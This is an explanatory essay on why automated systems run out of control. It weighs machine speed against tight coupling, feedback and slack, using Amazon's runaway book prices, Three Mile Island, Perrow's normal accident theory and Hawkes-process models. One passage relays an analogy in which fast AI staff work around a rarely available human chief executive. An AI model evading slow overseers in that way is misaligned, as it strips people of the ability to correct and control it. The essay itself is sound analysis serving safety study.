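# Tight Coupling, Feedback Loops and Speed as Causes of Runaway Automated Failure

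## What is in dispute when an automated system runs out of control?

A runaway failure is one that keeps growing or spreading through a system's own operation until something outside stops it or it reaches a limit. Trading programs have driven prices into a spiral this way, and computing services have overloaded themselves. Sociologists, engineers, physicists and economists have all written about such failures, and they disagree about why people lose control of them. Some blame speed, because machines act faster than people and institutions can respond. Others blame the way the parts of a system act on one another, and say speed makes a bad arrangement worse. The first group would therefore want to slow the machines, while the second would want to cut links between parts or add slack between them.

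Most of the well-known failures happened quickly, which makes the two views hard to tell apart. A slow failure is easier to analyze.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes the pattern Eisen found when he kept reloading the page. Each day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller named bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

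Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Bordeebook's rule is odder, but Eisen guessed that it might not own the book and would need a margin to cover buying profnath's copy if an order came in. Together, the rules multiplied prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and they doubled about every three days. On the second day of Eisen's watch, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate give a figure within fifty dollars of the $23,698,655.93 peak he recorded on 18 April.

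On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen wrote only that "somebody ultimately noticed". Neither the sellers nor Amazon answered CNN's questions for *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). The article reported that a new copy cost $976.98 by the following Monday and that Eisen thought the price was climbing again. If he was right, whoever stepped in had reset a price and left both formulas running.

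The two programs formed a loop of *reinforcing feedback*, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. When one seller's price rose, the other's rose in response, which pushed the first higher again. In *correcting feedback*, a deviation triggers action that reduces it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. A market usually corrects high prices because a seller who asks too much gets no orders and lowers the price. Nothing in the pattern that Eisen worked out suggests that either program took account of sales. A price ceiling would have been a crude correction. Victor Rosenman, who ran a company selling pricing software, told CNN that leaving one out was "a very basic mistake".

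*Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one part forces a change in another. The sociologist Charles Perrow calls parts tightly coupled when they have so little slack between them that a disturbance passes from one to the next before anyone can absorb it. *Slack* means spare time, stock, capacity or choice of method. The two sellers had a few hours of slack in every round that nobody used.

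Two quantities of time remain, and much of the dispute comes from running them together. *Pace* is how quickly a loop completes one round, here a day. *Correction delay* is the time from the start of a deviation to effective action against it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, split control into sensing, deciding and intervening, and any of these can eat up the delay. For the book, deciding and intervening needed a minute's work. Sensing took weeks. Starting from $134.97, the loop needs about 51 rounds to pass $23 million, so if the climb began near the price at which it ended, it had run for some seven weeks. Write g for the gain per round, τ for the time that a round takes and T for the correction delay. Then

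price when someone acts = starting price × g^(T/τ)

The exponent T/τ is the number of rounds the loop completes before anybody stops it. A fast machine or a slow or absent overseer raises this number. The base g depends on the two rules and the link between them, not on time. When g is below 1, the price will not climb, however many rounds the loop completes.

### The case for speed and the case for structure

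According to the speed explanation, people lose control because automated systems act faster than people and institutions can respond. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), is the classic statement of this view. A driver who sees the wall too late will hit it even with good brakes. Wiener's better point is that even a machine people can understand in principle may finish its task long before they have understood it, so their criticism comes too late to matter. He also pointed out that human control is itself a feedback process and depends on information. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but cannot stand, because they get no signals about where their limbs are. In the same way, people facing a machine that works at a pace they cannot match "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

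Writers on AI have revived the argument. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks from AI in critical infrastructure, describes a "speed-oversight gap" in which systems act faster than people can monitor, validate and approve their actions, and treats it as a qualitatively new problem. The newsletter Import AI (2025) relayed an analogy from Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, in which a human chief executive runs at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. Several working weeks pass every time the executive sleeps, and well-meaning staff find ways around a boss who is rarely available.

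In its strongest form, the speed explanation holds that some loops run too fast for people to correct. People need a second or so for a reflex and far longer for a judgement, and machines have no comparable limit. Once a loop completes thousands of rounds in that time, better training and clearer screens cannot help, and any correction has to come from another machine. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, also argue from empirical evidence that behaviour changes in kind, not just in speed, when people can no longer intervene in real time.

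The structure explanation attributes loss of control to how a system's parts interact. In a system with *interactive complexity*, Perrow's term, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly see. Tight coupling then spreads a problem from one part to the next, reinforcing feedback makes it grow, and similar reactions (many actors answering one signal in the same way because they share rules, data or models) push everything in one direction at once. Speed multiplies the damage. No single school holds exactly this view, which draws on four literatures that differ in how much importance speed has in them.

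Perrow's sociology of accidents supplies the terms "complexity" and "coupling". Systems engineers treat safety as a matter of control, which can fail even when every component works. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this to AI, arguing that each AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. They examine delay as one of several ways a control structure can break down. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give speed somewhat more weight. They find that late monitoring and late intervention can make an otherwise valid control action useless, and they leave open whether monitoring that lags by 30 minutes is adequate given how fast coding agents act. But they also describe safeguards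 that gradually lose their calibration and independence through ordinary working practice, which has little to do with machine speed.

Physicists who study markets add that the state of a system matters more than whatever sets it off. Chris Clearfield, a risk consultant, and James Owen Weatherall, who wrote *The Physics of Wall Street*, make this case in *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, a Nautilus essay on the sudden fall and recovery of US share prices in May 2010. They compare the market to a sandpile on which one more grain, no different from the others, starts an avalanche. They treat speed as an additional factor, since problems in computerised trading can develop faster than operators can respond. The fourth literature, on financial crises, is about herding and selling that feeds on itself. The historian Charles Kindleberger's sequence of displacement, take-off, exuberance, critical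 stage and crash fits bubbles from long before computerised trading.

The best argument for structure as the cause is that speed seems neither necessary nor sufficient for runaway failure. The book's price climbed only one step a day. Wiener himself imagined a bottle factory, set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Many fast systems also never run away. Rosenman told CNN that pricing programs may adjust prices a few times an hour, usually by a dollar or so.

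A defender of the speed explanation can fairly reply that what counts is speed relative to the overseer, and that the book's price moved quickly for sellers who, with more than a hundred items to manage, cannot watch prices by hand. But if "too fast" means only that T/τ was large, then anything that lengthens the correction delay counts as speed, including a missing alarm, a misleading display or an owner who does not look, which are all facts about structure. The speed explanation differs from the structural one only where the delay is already about as short as people can make it and the loop is still too fast for them to correct.

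### What "cause" and "amplifier" can mean

Two thought experiments can test the claim that speed merely amplifies failures. The slowing test makes every step of the system take longer but keeps its rules and links the same. If the failure still happens, only later, speed was an amplifier, and if it doesn't happen, speed was a cause. The loosening test keeps the pace the same but changes the structure by cutting a link, adding slack or making the actors respond differently from one another. If this prevents the failure, the structure was a cause. If each change prevents the failure on its own, the failure needed both conditions.

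The book passes the loosening test, because a $200 ceiling on both programs would have stopped the climb from $134.97 in the second round, whether a round took a day or a second. The slowing test has no clear result. If the programs had updated once a week and somebody had stepped in because the price had become absurd, the price would still have reached the same millions, only later, after about a year. If somebody had instead stepped in because of a routine check every seven weeks, the loop would have completed only seven rounds and the book would have cost a little over $700. Whether slower updates would have limited the failure therefore depends on whether the correction was triggered by the size of the error or by the calendar, and nobody outside the two firms knows which it was.

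Didier Sornette and S. von der Becke worked through a version of the slowing test for markets in Foresight's *Crashes and high frequency trading*, a review they wrote for the UK government in 2011. High-frequency trading is automated trading at very short intervals. Imagine it as a film, they suggest, and play the film slowly enough that one second becomes one trading day of 1962. A market that crashed once a year in 1962 would then crash about every four minutes at the new speed. They call the reasoning naive, and they set it among three possibilities for what happens as the shortest time between trades shrinks towards zero:

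- Prices over longer periods behave as before, and the extra speed does not matter to them.
- The same film runs faster. Crashes are no more common per trade, but they come more often per year.
- The shortest interval affects the organisation of the whole market, so that old patterns such as bubbles accelerate and new ones can appear.

"Amplifier" in the strict sense describes the second case. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people bear the losses per year, whatever the rate per trade. By Clearfield and Weatherall's account, the trading firm Knight Capital lost almost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes in 2012. At a hundredth of the pace, it would have lost far less in that time. Sornette and von der Becke think the third case plausible and conclude that high-frequency trading has made flash crashes more likely. But they attribute the underlying instability to adaptive strategies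 that crowd together and reinforce the trend, rather than to speed, and they think no level of technology changes that. Defenders of fast trading point out that the US market had a flash crash in May 1962. The Foresight review accepts the parallel but replies, correctly, that it shows only that such a crash can happen without fast trading, not whether fast trading makes one more likely.

Investigators can seldom run either test on a real accident, because it happens once and they cannot rerun it at half speed. Comparing the years before and after automation does not help much, because automation tends to change speed and structure together. For example, the computers that shortened trading times also joined exchanges, data providers and trading firms into one network of interacting technology.

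The explanations are also hard to test separately. When an exchange halts trading after a sharp fall, it slows the market, cuts the link between one sale and the next, and gives absent buyers time to arrive. Clearfield and Weatherall count such pauses as a way of reducing tight coupling, but someone who favors the speed explanation would count them as evidence for speed. The explanations overlap partly by definition, because slack is partly spare time, and it is hard to take time out of a system without tightening its coupling.

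Incomplete records add to the difficulty. Although the book's case involved only two sellers and two formulas, the public never learned when the loop started, who broke it or why bordeebook chose a multiplier of 1.270589. Computer models avoid some of this difficulty because a modeller can change the speed while keeping every rule fixed. Sornette and von der Becke recommend market models with many simulated traders for such questions, but warn that these models are hard to calibrate and that changing a single parameter can alter the outcome.

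## What does normal accident theory say makes failures uncontrollable?

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is unusually well documented. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, published a log accurate to a tenth of a second, and a presidential commission questioned the people who had been in the control room. Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the commission, and by 1984 he had developed his argument into a general theory of accidents. The accident helps explain the theory's two central terms, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

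### Three Mile Island, step by step

A reactor of this type heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. This coolant passes through steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds part water and part steam, keeps the coolant's pressure steady. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the sequence of events.

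At 4:00:36 a.m., a pump feeding the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air system that worked some valves. With no fresh water to boil, the generators carried away less heat. The coolant grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out pressure. Eight seconds after the pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. So far, the valve and the rods had worked as designed.

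The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A panel light showed that the power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. At 14 seconds one of them saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators had started. He did not see two lights showing that closed valves were blocking both emergency lines. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds.

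At two minutes the coolant's pressure fell sharply, and two large pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes later, one of them shut off one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. At five and a half minutes the coolant began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer, raising the level there further. This made the crew even surer that they had too much water, and they began draining some off. The crew was now part of a reinforcing feedback loop, in which less coolant meant more steam, the steam raised the level on the gauge, and the higher level led the crew to remove coolant.

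About a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes. Craig Faust, an operator, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Eight minutes in, someone noticed the closed emergency valves and Faust opened them. The eight minutes without that water made no significant difference to the outcome, but the discovery distracted the crew from the leak. Other signs pointed to the leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but it had run hot for weeks because one of the valves there always leaked a little. At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the building's sump. Soon after five the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water, and by 5:41 the crew had switched off all four to protect them.

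At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. Edward Frederick, another operator, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. Nobody restored full injection for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two thirds of the twelve-foot core may have been above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F. More than half of the core melted.

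In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow (2001) counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

The first two minutes went too fast for anyone to think, but the core was lost later. About 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped over the first 100 minutes, or 320 a minute. The injection pumps supplied three times as much at full flow, so they could replace the lost coolant until the crew turned them down. The correction delay was two hours and 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent sensing and deciding, since the fix was to close one valve. A light wired to the actual position of the relief valve would probably have let the crew stop the accident, however fast it was moving.

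The slowing test gives a less clear result for Three Mile Island. If everything in the plant had taken ten times as long, the panel would have misled the crew just as badly, but people from outside would still have arrived when they did. The supervisor who came on shift more than two hours into the accident would have arrived at the equivalent of its fourteenth minute, long before the water fell below the top of the core. If the valve was closed because someone new had looked at the problem, a slower reactor would probably have survived. So pace mattered, but on a scale of hours, because the crew took so long to give up a wrong idea.

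### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) defines an interaction as *linear* if it is part of the expected sequence of work or if people can plainly see it coming. For example, a crane operator whose cable fails above a boiler knows what is about to happen, although nobody planned it. The remaining interactions, which nobody intended or which designers intended but operators rarely encounter, are *complex*.

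One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that lay closer to the surface than the charts showed. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it so that more flowed in. It then leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, a path the designers had not intended, and evaporated there until a spark ignited it. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained team opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship, believing that the oil was still producing explosive gas. The explosions had come from three small, empty gas tanks stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat.

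Perrow lists eight marks of a complex system:

- parts that sit close together
- single components that serve several functions, so that one fault hits them all
- interconnected subsystems
- few possible substitutions
- feedback loops
- controls that affect one another
- indirect information
- limited understanding of the process

Three Mile Island had most of the features on Perrow's list. For example, the crew had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer. The list does not separate reinforcing feedback loops from correcting ones, an omission that matters a good deal for runaway failure. Perrow adds that complexity is a matter of degree and that most interactions are linear even in the most complex systems.

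Coupling has its own criteria:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
| --- | --- |
| The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Steps come in one fixed order | People can change the order |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack in resources |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | Buffers and backups often turn up by luck |
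| Few substitutes, all planned | Substitutes turn up by luck |

Crossing the two scales gives Perrow's chart, here with some of the systems he placed in it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

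When part of a dam fails, engineers can see why, even if they cannot stop it. A university often surprises its staff, but somebody finds another teacher or reverses a bad decision, and little harm follows. Only systems in the top right cell are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity keeps the operators from knowing what is wrong, and tight coupling lets the damage spread while they find out. Perrow calls the result a system accident, or a normal accident. He writes that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once", and by "normal" he means that the possibility comes with the design, not that such accidents happen often.

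### Who should decide, and whether safety devices help

Tight coupling and complexity also call for opposite ways of organising control. Perrow argues that processes in a tightly coupled system are "fast and invariant" and only the top level has a view of the whole, so authority should be central. In a complex system, only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so authority should lie with them. He thinks it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both. Most of the risky systems he studied erred towards centralisation.

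The rule about the pressurizer shows how hard the dilemma is. It came from above and did not fit the accident, but the operators also misread the hot drain pipe. Babcock & Wilcox then issued new instructions that favoured keeping the injection pumps on. Months later these proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them, and the industry went back to something close to the old version.

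Perrow argues that adding safety equipment does not solve the problem, because each device brings parts and links that can also fail. At Three Mile Island, the normal backup for cooling the reactor leaked so badly that staff did not trust it. They released radioactive gas by another route, which caused the largest puff of the accident. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, the builders had fitted a piece of zirconium as an extra precaution. In 1966 it broke off, blocked the flow of coolant and led to a partial meltdown.

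The systems engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, tell the Fermi story and accept the point about redundancy. But they reject Perrow's conclusion that nobody should build complex, tightly coupled systems that could fail catastrophically. They argue that redundancy is among the least effective ways to make something safe. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material, remove needless complexity, separate parts or add interlocks that block a dangerous action. They also don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, since lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks.

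That answers the claim that every safety measure makes things worse. It does less damage to the rest of the theory, because several of these remedies reduce complexity and coupling. Perrow himself made a similar proposal in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), which was to divide a system into units joined by monitored links and accept some loss of efficiency. The remaining dispute is over dangerous systems that nobody can redesign this way, such as existing nuclear plants, which Perrow would close.

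### Pace and slack

Perrow's definition of tight coupling includes speed, which complicates citing him against the speed explanation. In the opening pages of *Normal Accidents*, he says tight coupling means that "processes happen very fast and can't be turned off", that nobody can isolate the failed parts, or that production has no other safe way to continue. His first criterion is time-dependence, which he illustrates with chemical reactions that are almost instantaneous. Later summaries emphasize time-dependence even more. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short account of the book from a US health agency, defines tight coupling by processes that are "intrinsically time-dependent". Under such a definition, a critic who blames a failure on tight coupling rather than speed may be describing the same cause in different words.

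But a process that is fast and a process that cannot wait are different things, and Perrow's wording runs them together. A little arithmetic separates them. For a disturbance that steadily uses something up,

time available = reserve ÷ rate of loss

and people keep control if their correction delay is shorter than the time available. Pace sets the rate of loss. The reserve is a form of slack, and a designer can change it while leaving the pace alone.

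Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, reports that steam generators of the Babcock & Wilcox design used at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 in one competing design and 30 in another. He calls this an "instance of tight coupling". A generator that holds more water takes longer to boil dry at the same heat, so a design can allow more time without producing less power. Babcock & Wilcox officials argued that their design had advantages in other kinds of accident. It also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved the owners expensive downtime.

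Air traffic is fast but has slack. An airliner covers about eight nautical miles a minute, yet controllers' mistakes seldom end in a collision. Dulac and colleagues credit two design choices for this. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm. Doubling the gap between two aircraft doubles the time available without either having to slow down. Perrow likewise says that air traffic was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became feasible.

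A dam can fail slowly and still have almost no slack. The Teton dam in Idaho gave a few hours' warning before it collapsed in 1976, far longer than a reactor or a trading program usually allows, but nobody could save it. Engineers had no second dam to switch to and could not stop the river. The only slack was downstream, where people had time to leave, and few died. When a wave overtopped the Vaiont dam in Italy in 1963, the people below had no warning, and some 3,000 died by Perrow's count.

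Pace and slack are therefore separable, though not wholly independent. Halving the rate of loss doubles the time available, as doubling the reserve does, so a defender of the speed explanation can say that slowing a system creates slack. That is true of slack in time, but slowing a plant doesn't give it a second way to cool its core or let its steps run in a different order. Five of Perrow's six criteria for tight coupling concern constraints like these, and a slow system can meet all five.

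The desire for speed also helps create the tight coupling that lets small failures spread, because owners couple their plants tightly to get the highest throughput. Perrow blames competition for demands to run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger". He never ranks speed against coupling, so the claim that speed is only an amplifier comes from later writers. He argues that people lose control when they cannot understand a disturbance in the time available, which depends on both the system's pace and its slack.

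### Objections, replies and one statistical test

By contrast, Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and other researchers started from the observation that some organisations do dangerous work quickly for years with few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and power grid management. They called such organisations high reliability organisations, and counted tight coupling and operations on a cycle of seconds among their defining traits. They credited the good record to training, learning from near misses, backup systems and a shared commitment to safety. If they are right, neither speed nor tight coupling makes disaster inevitable.

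Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors and keeps gaps between aircraft, and the carriers, which the researchers observed in peacetime, could delay or divert their aircraft. The researchers wrote that these organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, which almost by definition rules out interactive complexity. The label "high reliability" is also loose. Roberts would apply it to an organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, a standard that almost any organisation still in business would meet. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability account weaker.

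This defence fails if a system's safety is the evidence that it was loosely coupled, because then no safe system can count against Perrow's theory. It works for air traffic because the gaps and sectors can be observed without looking at the accident record. It proves nothing if nobody rated the coupling beforehand.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial accidents, objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are too ill-defined to show which ones it covers, and that it has little to offer policy. Perrow's own writing supports the objection about definitions. His lists give limited scope for substitution as a mark of both complexity and tight coupling, and in 1981 he still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. Two people using his criteria could easily put the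 same plant in different cells.

Perrow also conceded that his theory does not cover several major accidents. He does not count the *Challenger* explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) classes neither as a normal accident.

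Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, goes further and disputes the theory's founding case. He argues that management failures, above all in passing on information, adequately explain the accident, and considerable evidence supports him. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection pumps. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo asking the firm to warn its customers. The memo sat for months in the department that dealt with customers, until one manager asked another about it at the water cooler and was told it was "okay, no problem". Nobody sent the warning until after Three Mile Island.

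Perrow first told this story as evidence for his own theory. He points out that utilities filed some 2,000 event reports a year, and that only hindsight shows which one mattered. Plants were also loosely coupled to one another, which weakened the warning. But he later defined a normal accident as one that happens although everyone tries very hard to play safe, and he wrote that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard. By that definition, Hopkins is right that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident.

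Even if Three Mile Island was not a "normal accident", Perrow's theory still helps explain why it was hard to control. Hopkins explains why the crew lacked the right instruction when the accident began. Perrow explains why experienced people then misread the plant for more than two hours, and why experts who arrived later were puzzled too. A better-run company might have prevented this accident, but its operators might still have been unable to understand what the plant was doing in the next one.

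Statistical evidence is scarce. Wolf (2001), in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, notes that hardly anyone had tested the theory since 1984. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its reliability (p = .01). He treats resources, which are slack in Perrow's terms, as an organisational factor tied to coupling. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study of 70 US refineries over the same years, controls for complexity and coupling and finds the same level of significance for accidental releases of hazardous substances.

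These results fit the idea that slack affects failure, but "validated" is a strong word for them. A p-value does not show how large an effect is. A refinery with resources to spare may also have better managers, as Hopkins would expect. The comparison also cannot separate pace from slack, because every plant in the sample refines oil and there is no slower industry to compare them with.

### Why Perrow left out the crisis of 2008

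The year 2000 computer problem was a large natural test of normal accident theory. Many people feared that software unable to handle the date would fail everywhere at once and that the failures would combine. Engineers fixed many of the problems beforehand, and the faults that occurred, in cash machines, credit card systems and power plants, stayed isolated. Perrow found this reassuring and concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems and that the links between such systems may be looser than he and others had thought.

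In the same 2001 article, Perrow named global financial markets as a possible addition to the dangerous class. After the 2008 crash, other scholars took up the suggestion and called the crash a normal accident, but he disagreed. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) grants that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but blames the behaviour of key people in finance who knew how much danger they were creating for everyone else, and even for their own firms. He argues that the system's structure only helped them deceive others and spread the damage further. He adds that risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies and investors such as Warren Buffett had given warnings for years, but the firms were earning too much to listen.

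He thus treated structure as an amplifier, the role that critics of the speed explanation usually give to speed. His denial also sets a condition for anyone who applies his theory to a market or to software. A collapse in a complex, tightly coupled system is a normal accident only if the people in charge were trying to prevent it and were unable to foresee it.

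## Does making a feedback loop faster make it more likely to run away?

Perrow's lists can be used to place a plant on a chart, but not to work out what would change if the plant ran faster. That requires a quantitative model of a feedback loop. The statistician Alan Hawkes published one in 1971 that seismologists apply to aftershocks. Each earthquake makes others more likely, those do the same, and the effect fades over time. Physicists who study markets use the same model, since price changes also come in clusters.

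### How many events one event triggers

A Hawkes process is a stream of events that arrive at a changing rate. Part of the rate, μ, is a background of events from outside, such as price changes that follow news. The rest comes from the stream's own past. Every event raises the rate by an amount a, and this extra rate then fades at speed b:

rate at time t = μ + the sum, over all past events, of a·exp(−b × time since that event)

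If b is 1 per minute, an event's influence falls to 37 percent of its first strength after one minute and to 14 percent after two. Adding up one event's influence over all later time gives the average number of further events that it triggers directly. This number is the *branching ratio*:

n = a/b

Suppose n is 0.8, so each price move triggers 0.8 further moves on average. If news moves a price once, that move triggers 0.8 more, then 0.64, then 0.512, and the whole series, including the first move, adds up to 1/(1 − n), or 5 moves. Four of the five come from the market's own reactions, so n is also the share of all moves that the system produces by itself. The total rises steeply as n approaches 1, to 10 moves at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99.

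When n is above 1, the series has no finite sum. If activity is at A events a minute, far above the background rate, new events add aA to the rate each minute and the fading of old ones subtracts bA. Since n = a/b, the difference is b(n − 1)A, so activity grows exponentially at the rate b(n − 1).

Not every trigger sets off such growth, because a chain can die out by chance if its first few events trigger nothing. A chain dies out only if every chain started by its first event also dies out, so in this model the probability q that a chain dies out satisfies q = exp(−n(1 − q)). For n = 1.2, q is about 0.69, so a single trigger has about a 31 percent chance of starting a runaway.

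### The same loop on a faster clock

If every reaction in the loop becomes ten times as fast and nothing else changes, each event's influence is ten times as strong at first and fades ten times as quickly. So a and b both rise tenfold and n stays the same. The equation for q contains only n, so a trigger still has a 31 percent chance of starting a runaway. The growth rate, b(n − 1), rises tenfold because b does.

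The table shows both cases for three speeds, with a correction delay of ten minutes.

| How fast reactions fade (b) | n = 0.8: events per trigger | n = 0.8: time for a burst to fade to 37 percent | n = 1.2: growth in activity before correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per hour | 5 | 5 hours | 1.03-fold |
| 1 per minute | 5 | 5 minutes | 7.4-fold |
| 1 per second | 5 | 5 seconds | to the system's limits |

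In the bottom right cell the formula gives exp(120), a number with 53 digits. No real system reaches that level, because activity would have grown a millionfold after 69 seconds, and by then the system would have run out of buyers, memory or something else it needs.

A loop with n = 0.8, in which each event triggers 0.8 further events on average, cannot run away at any speed. Each initial event leads to an average of five events in total, including itself, and speeding up the loop packs them into less time. This can still do harm, because a server that could handle five thousand requests over five hours may collapse if they arrive in five seconds. Recovery also slows as n approaches 1. A burst takes about 1/(b(1 − n)) to fade, where 1/b is the loop's average reaction time, so a loop that reacts in one second takes about 100 seconds to settle when n is 0.99.

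Speed appears in the exponent here, as it did for the two Amazon pricing programs. But speeding up the loop leaves n unchanged only if a and b rise in proportion, which seldom happens in real systems. Suppose traders start to respond twice as fast to each price move, but each move goes on attracting responses for as long as before. Then a doubles, b stays the same, and a loop with n = 0.6 now has n = 1.2. If the moves instead lose their influence twice as quickly while traders respond at the old rate, n falls to 0.3. A defender of the speed explanation can fairly cite the first case, because faster reactions turned a stable loop into a runaway. A critic can also correctly say that each event now draws twice as many reactions, and that a limit on reactions per event would have prevented the runaway without slowing anyone down.

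### When the correction has to keep up

Pace matters in a stronger way once somebody tries to steer a growing process instead of just stopping it. Let x be the deviation from where things should be, growing at rate r. The controller pushes back with strength k in proportion to the deviation, but seeing and acting take a time T, so the push always answers the deviation of T earlier:

rate of change of x = r·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

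Without the delay, any k greater than r would bring x back to zero. With the delay, k must still exceed r, but if it is too large the correction overshoots, and the safe range narrows as the delay lengthens. When rT is 0.5, k has to lie between r and about 2.5r. When rT is 0.9, the upper limit is about 1.17r. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025), a mathematical study of delayed control, proves that at rT = 1 the process is unstable for every k. A process that grows at rate r doubles every 0.69/r, so the delay must stay below about 1.44 doubling times for the controller to stabilize it.

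For the Hawkes loop, r is b(n − 1), so the condition becomes b(n − 1)T < 1. With n = 1.2 and a ten-minute delay, the product is 0.03 at b = 1 per hour, and steering is easy. At b = 1 per minute it is 2, and steering fails. Steering starts to fail at one reaction every two minutes. The two loops have the same rules and links, so by the slowing test, speed is a cause of the loss of control here. This holds only while the correction delay stays at ten minutes, because slowing the controller by the same factor would leave rT unchanged. Lowering n can also restore control. At b = 1 per minute, cutting n from 1.2 to 1.05 reduces the product to 0.5.

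The requirement to keep rT below 1 applies only to steering the process. Someone who can shut off the loop only has to tolerate growth by a factor of exp(rT) before the shutdown takes effect. A controller can also exceed the limit by predicting the state the process will be in when the correction takes effect, and correcting for that state. This requires an accurate model of the process, which people facing interactive complexity don't have.

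Delay can even make a loop run away when it contains no reinforcing feedback at all. Imagine a program that keeps a warehouse at its target stock. It orders goods in proportion to the shortfall, at a rate k per day, and deliveries take T days. The program does not count goods already on the way. Then

rate of change of x = −k·x(t − T)

*Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (2008), a paper on control theory, describes this loop with k equal to 1. A steady swing fits the equation only if the delay is a quarter of the swing's period, which happens when kT equals π/2, or about 1.57. The swings shrink when kT is below that value and grow when it is above, until the warehouse is empty or full. If deliveries take two days and k is 0.5 per day, kT is 1 and the stock settles. If the manager then makes the program react twice as fast, kT is 2 and the swings grow.

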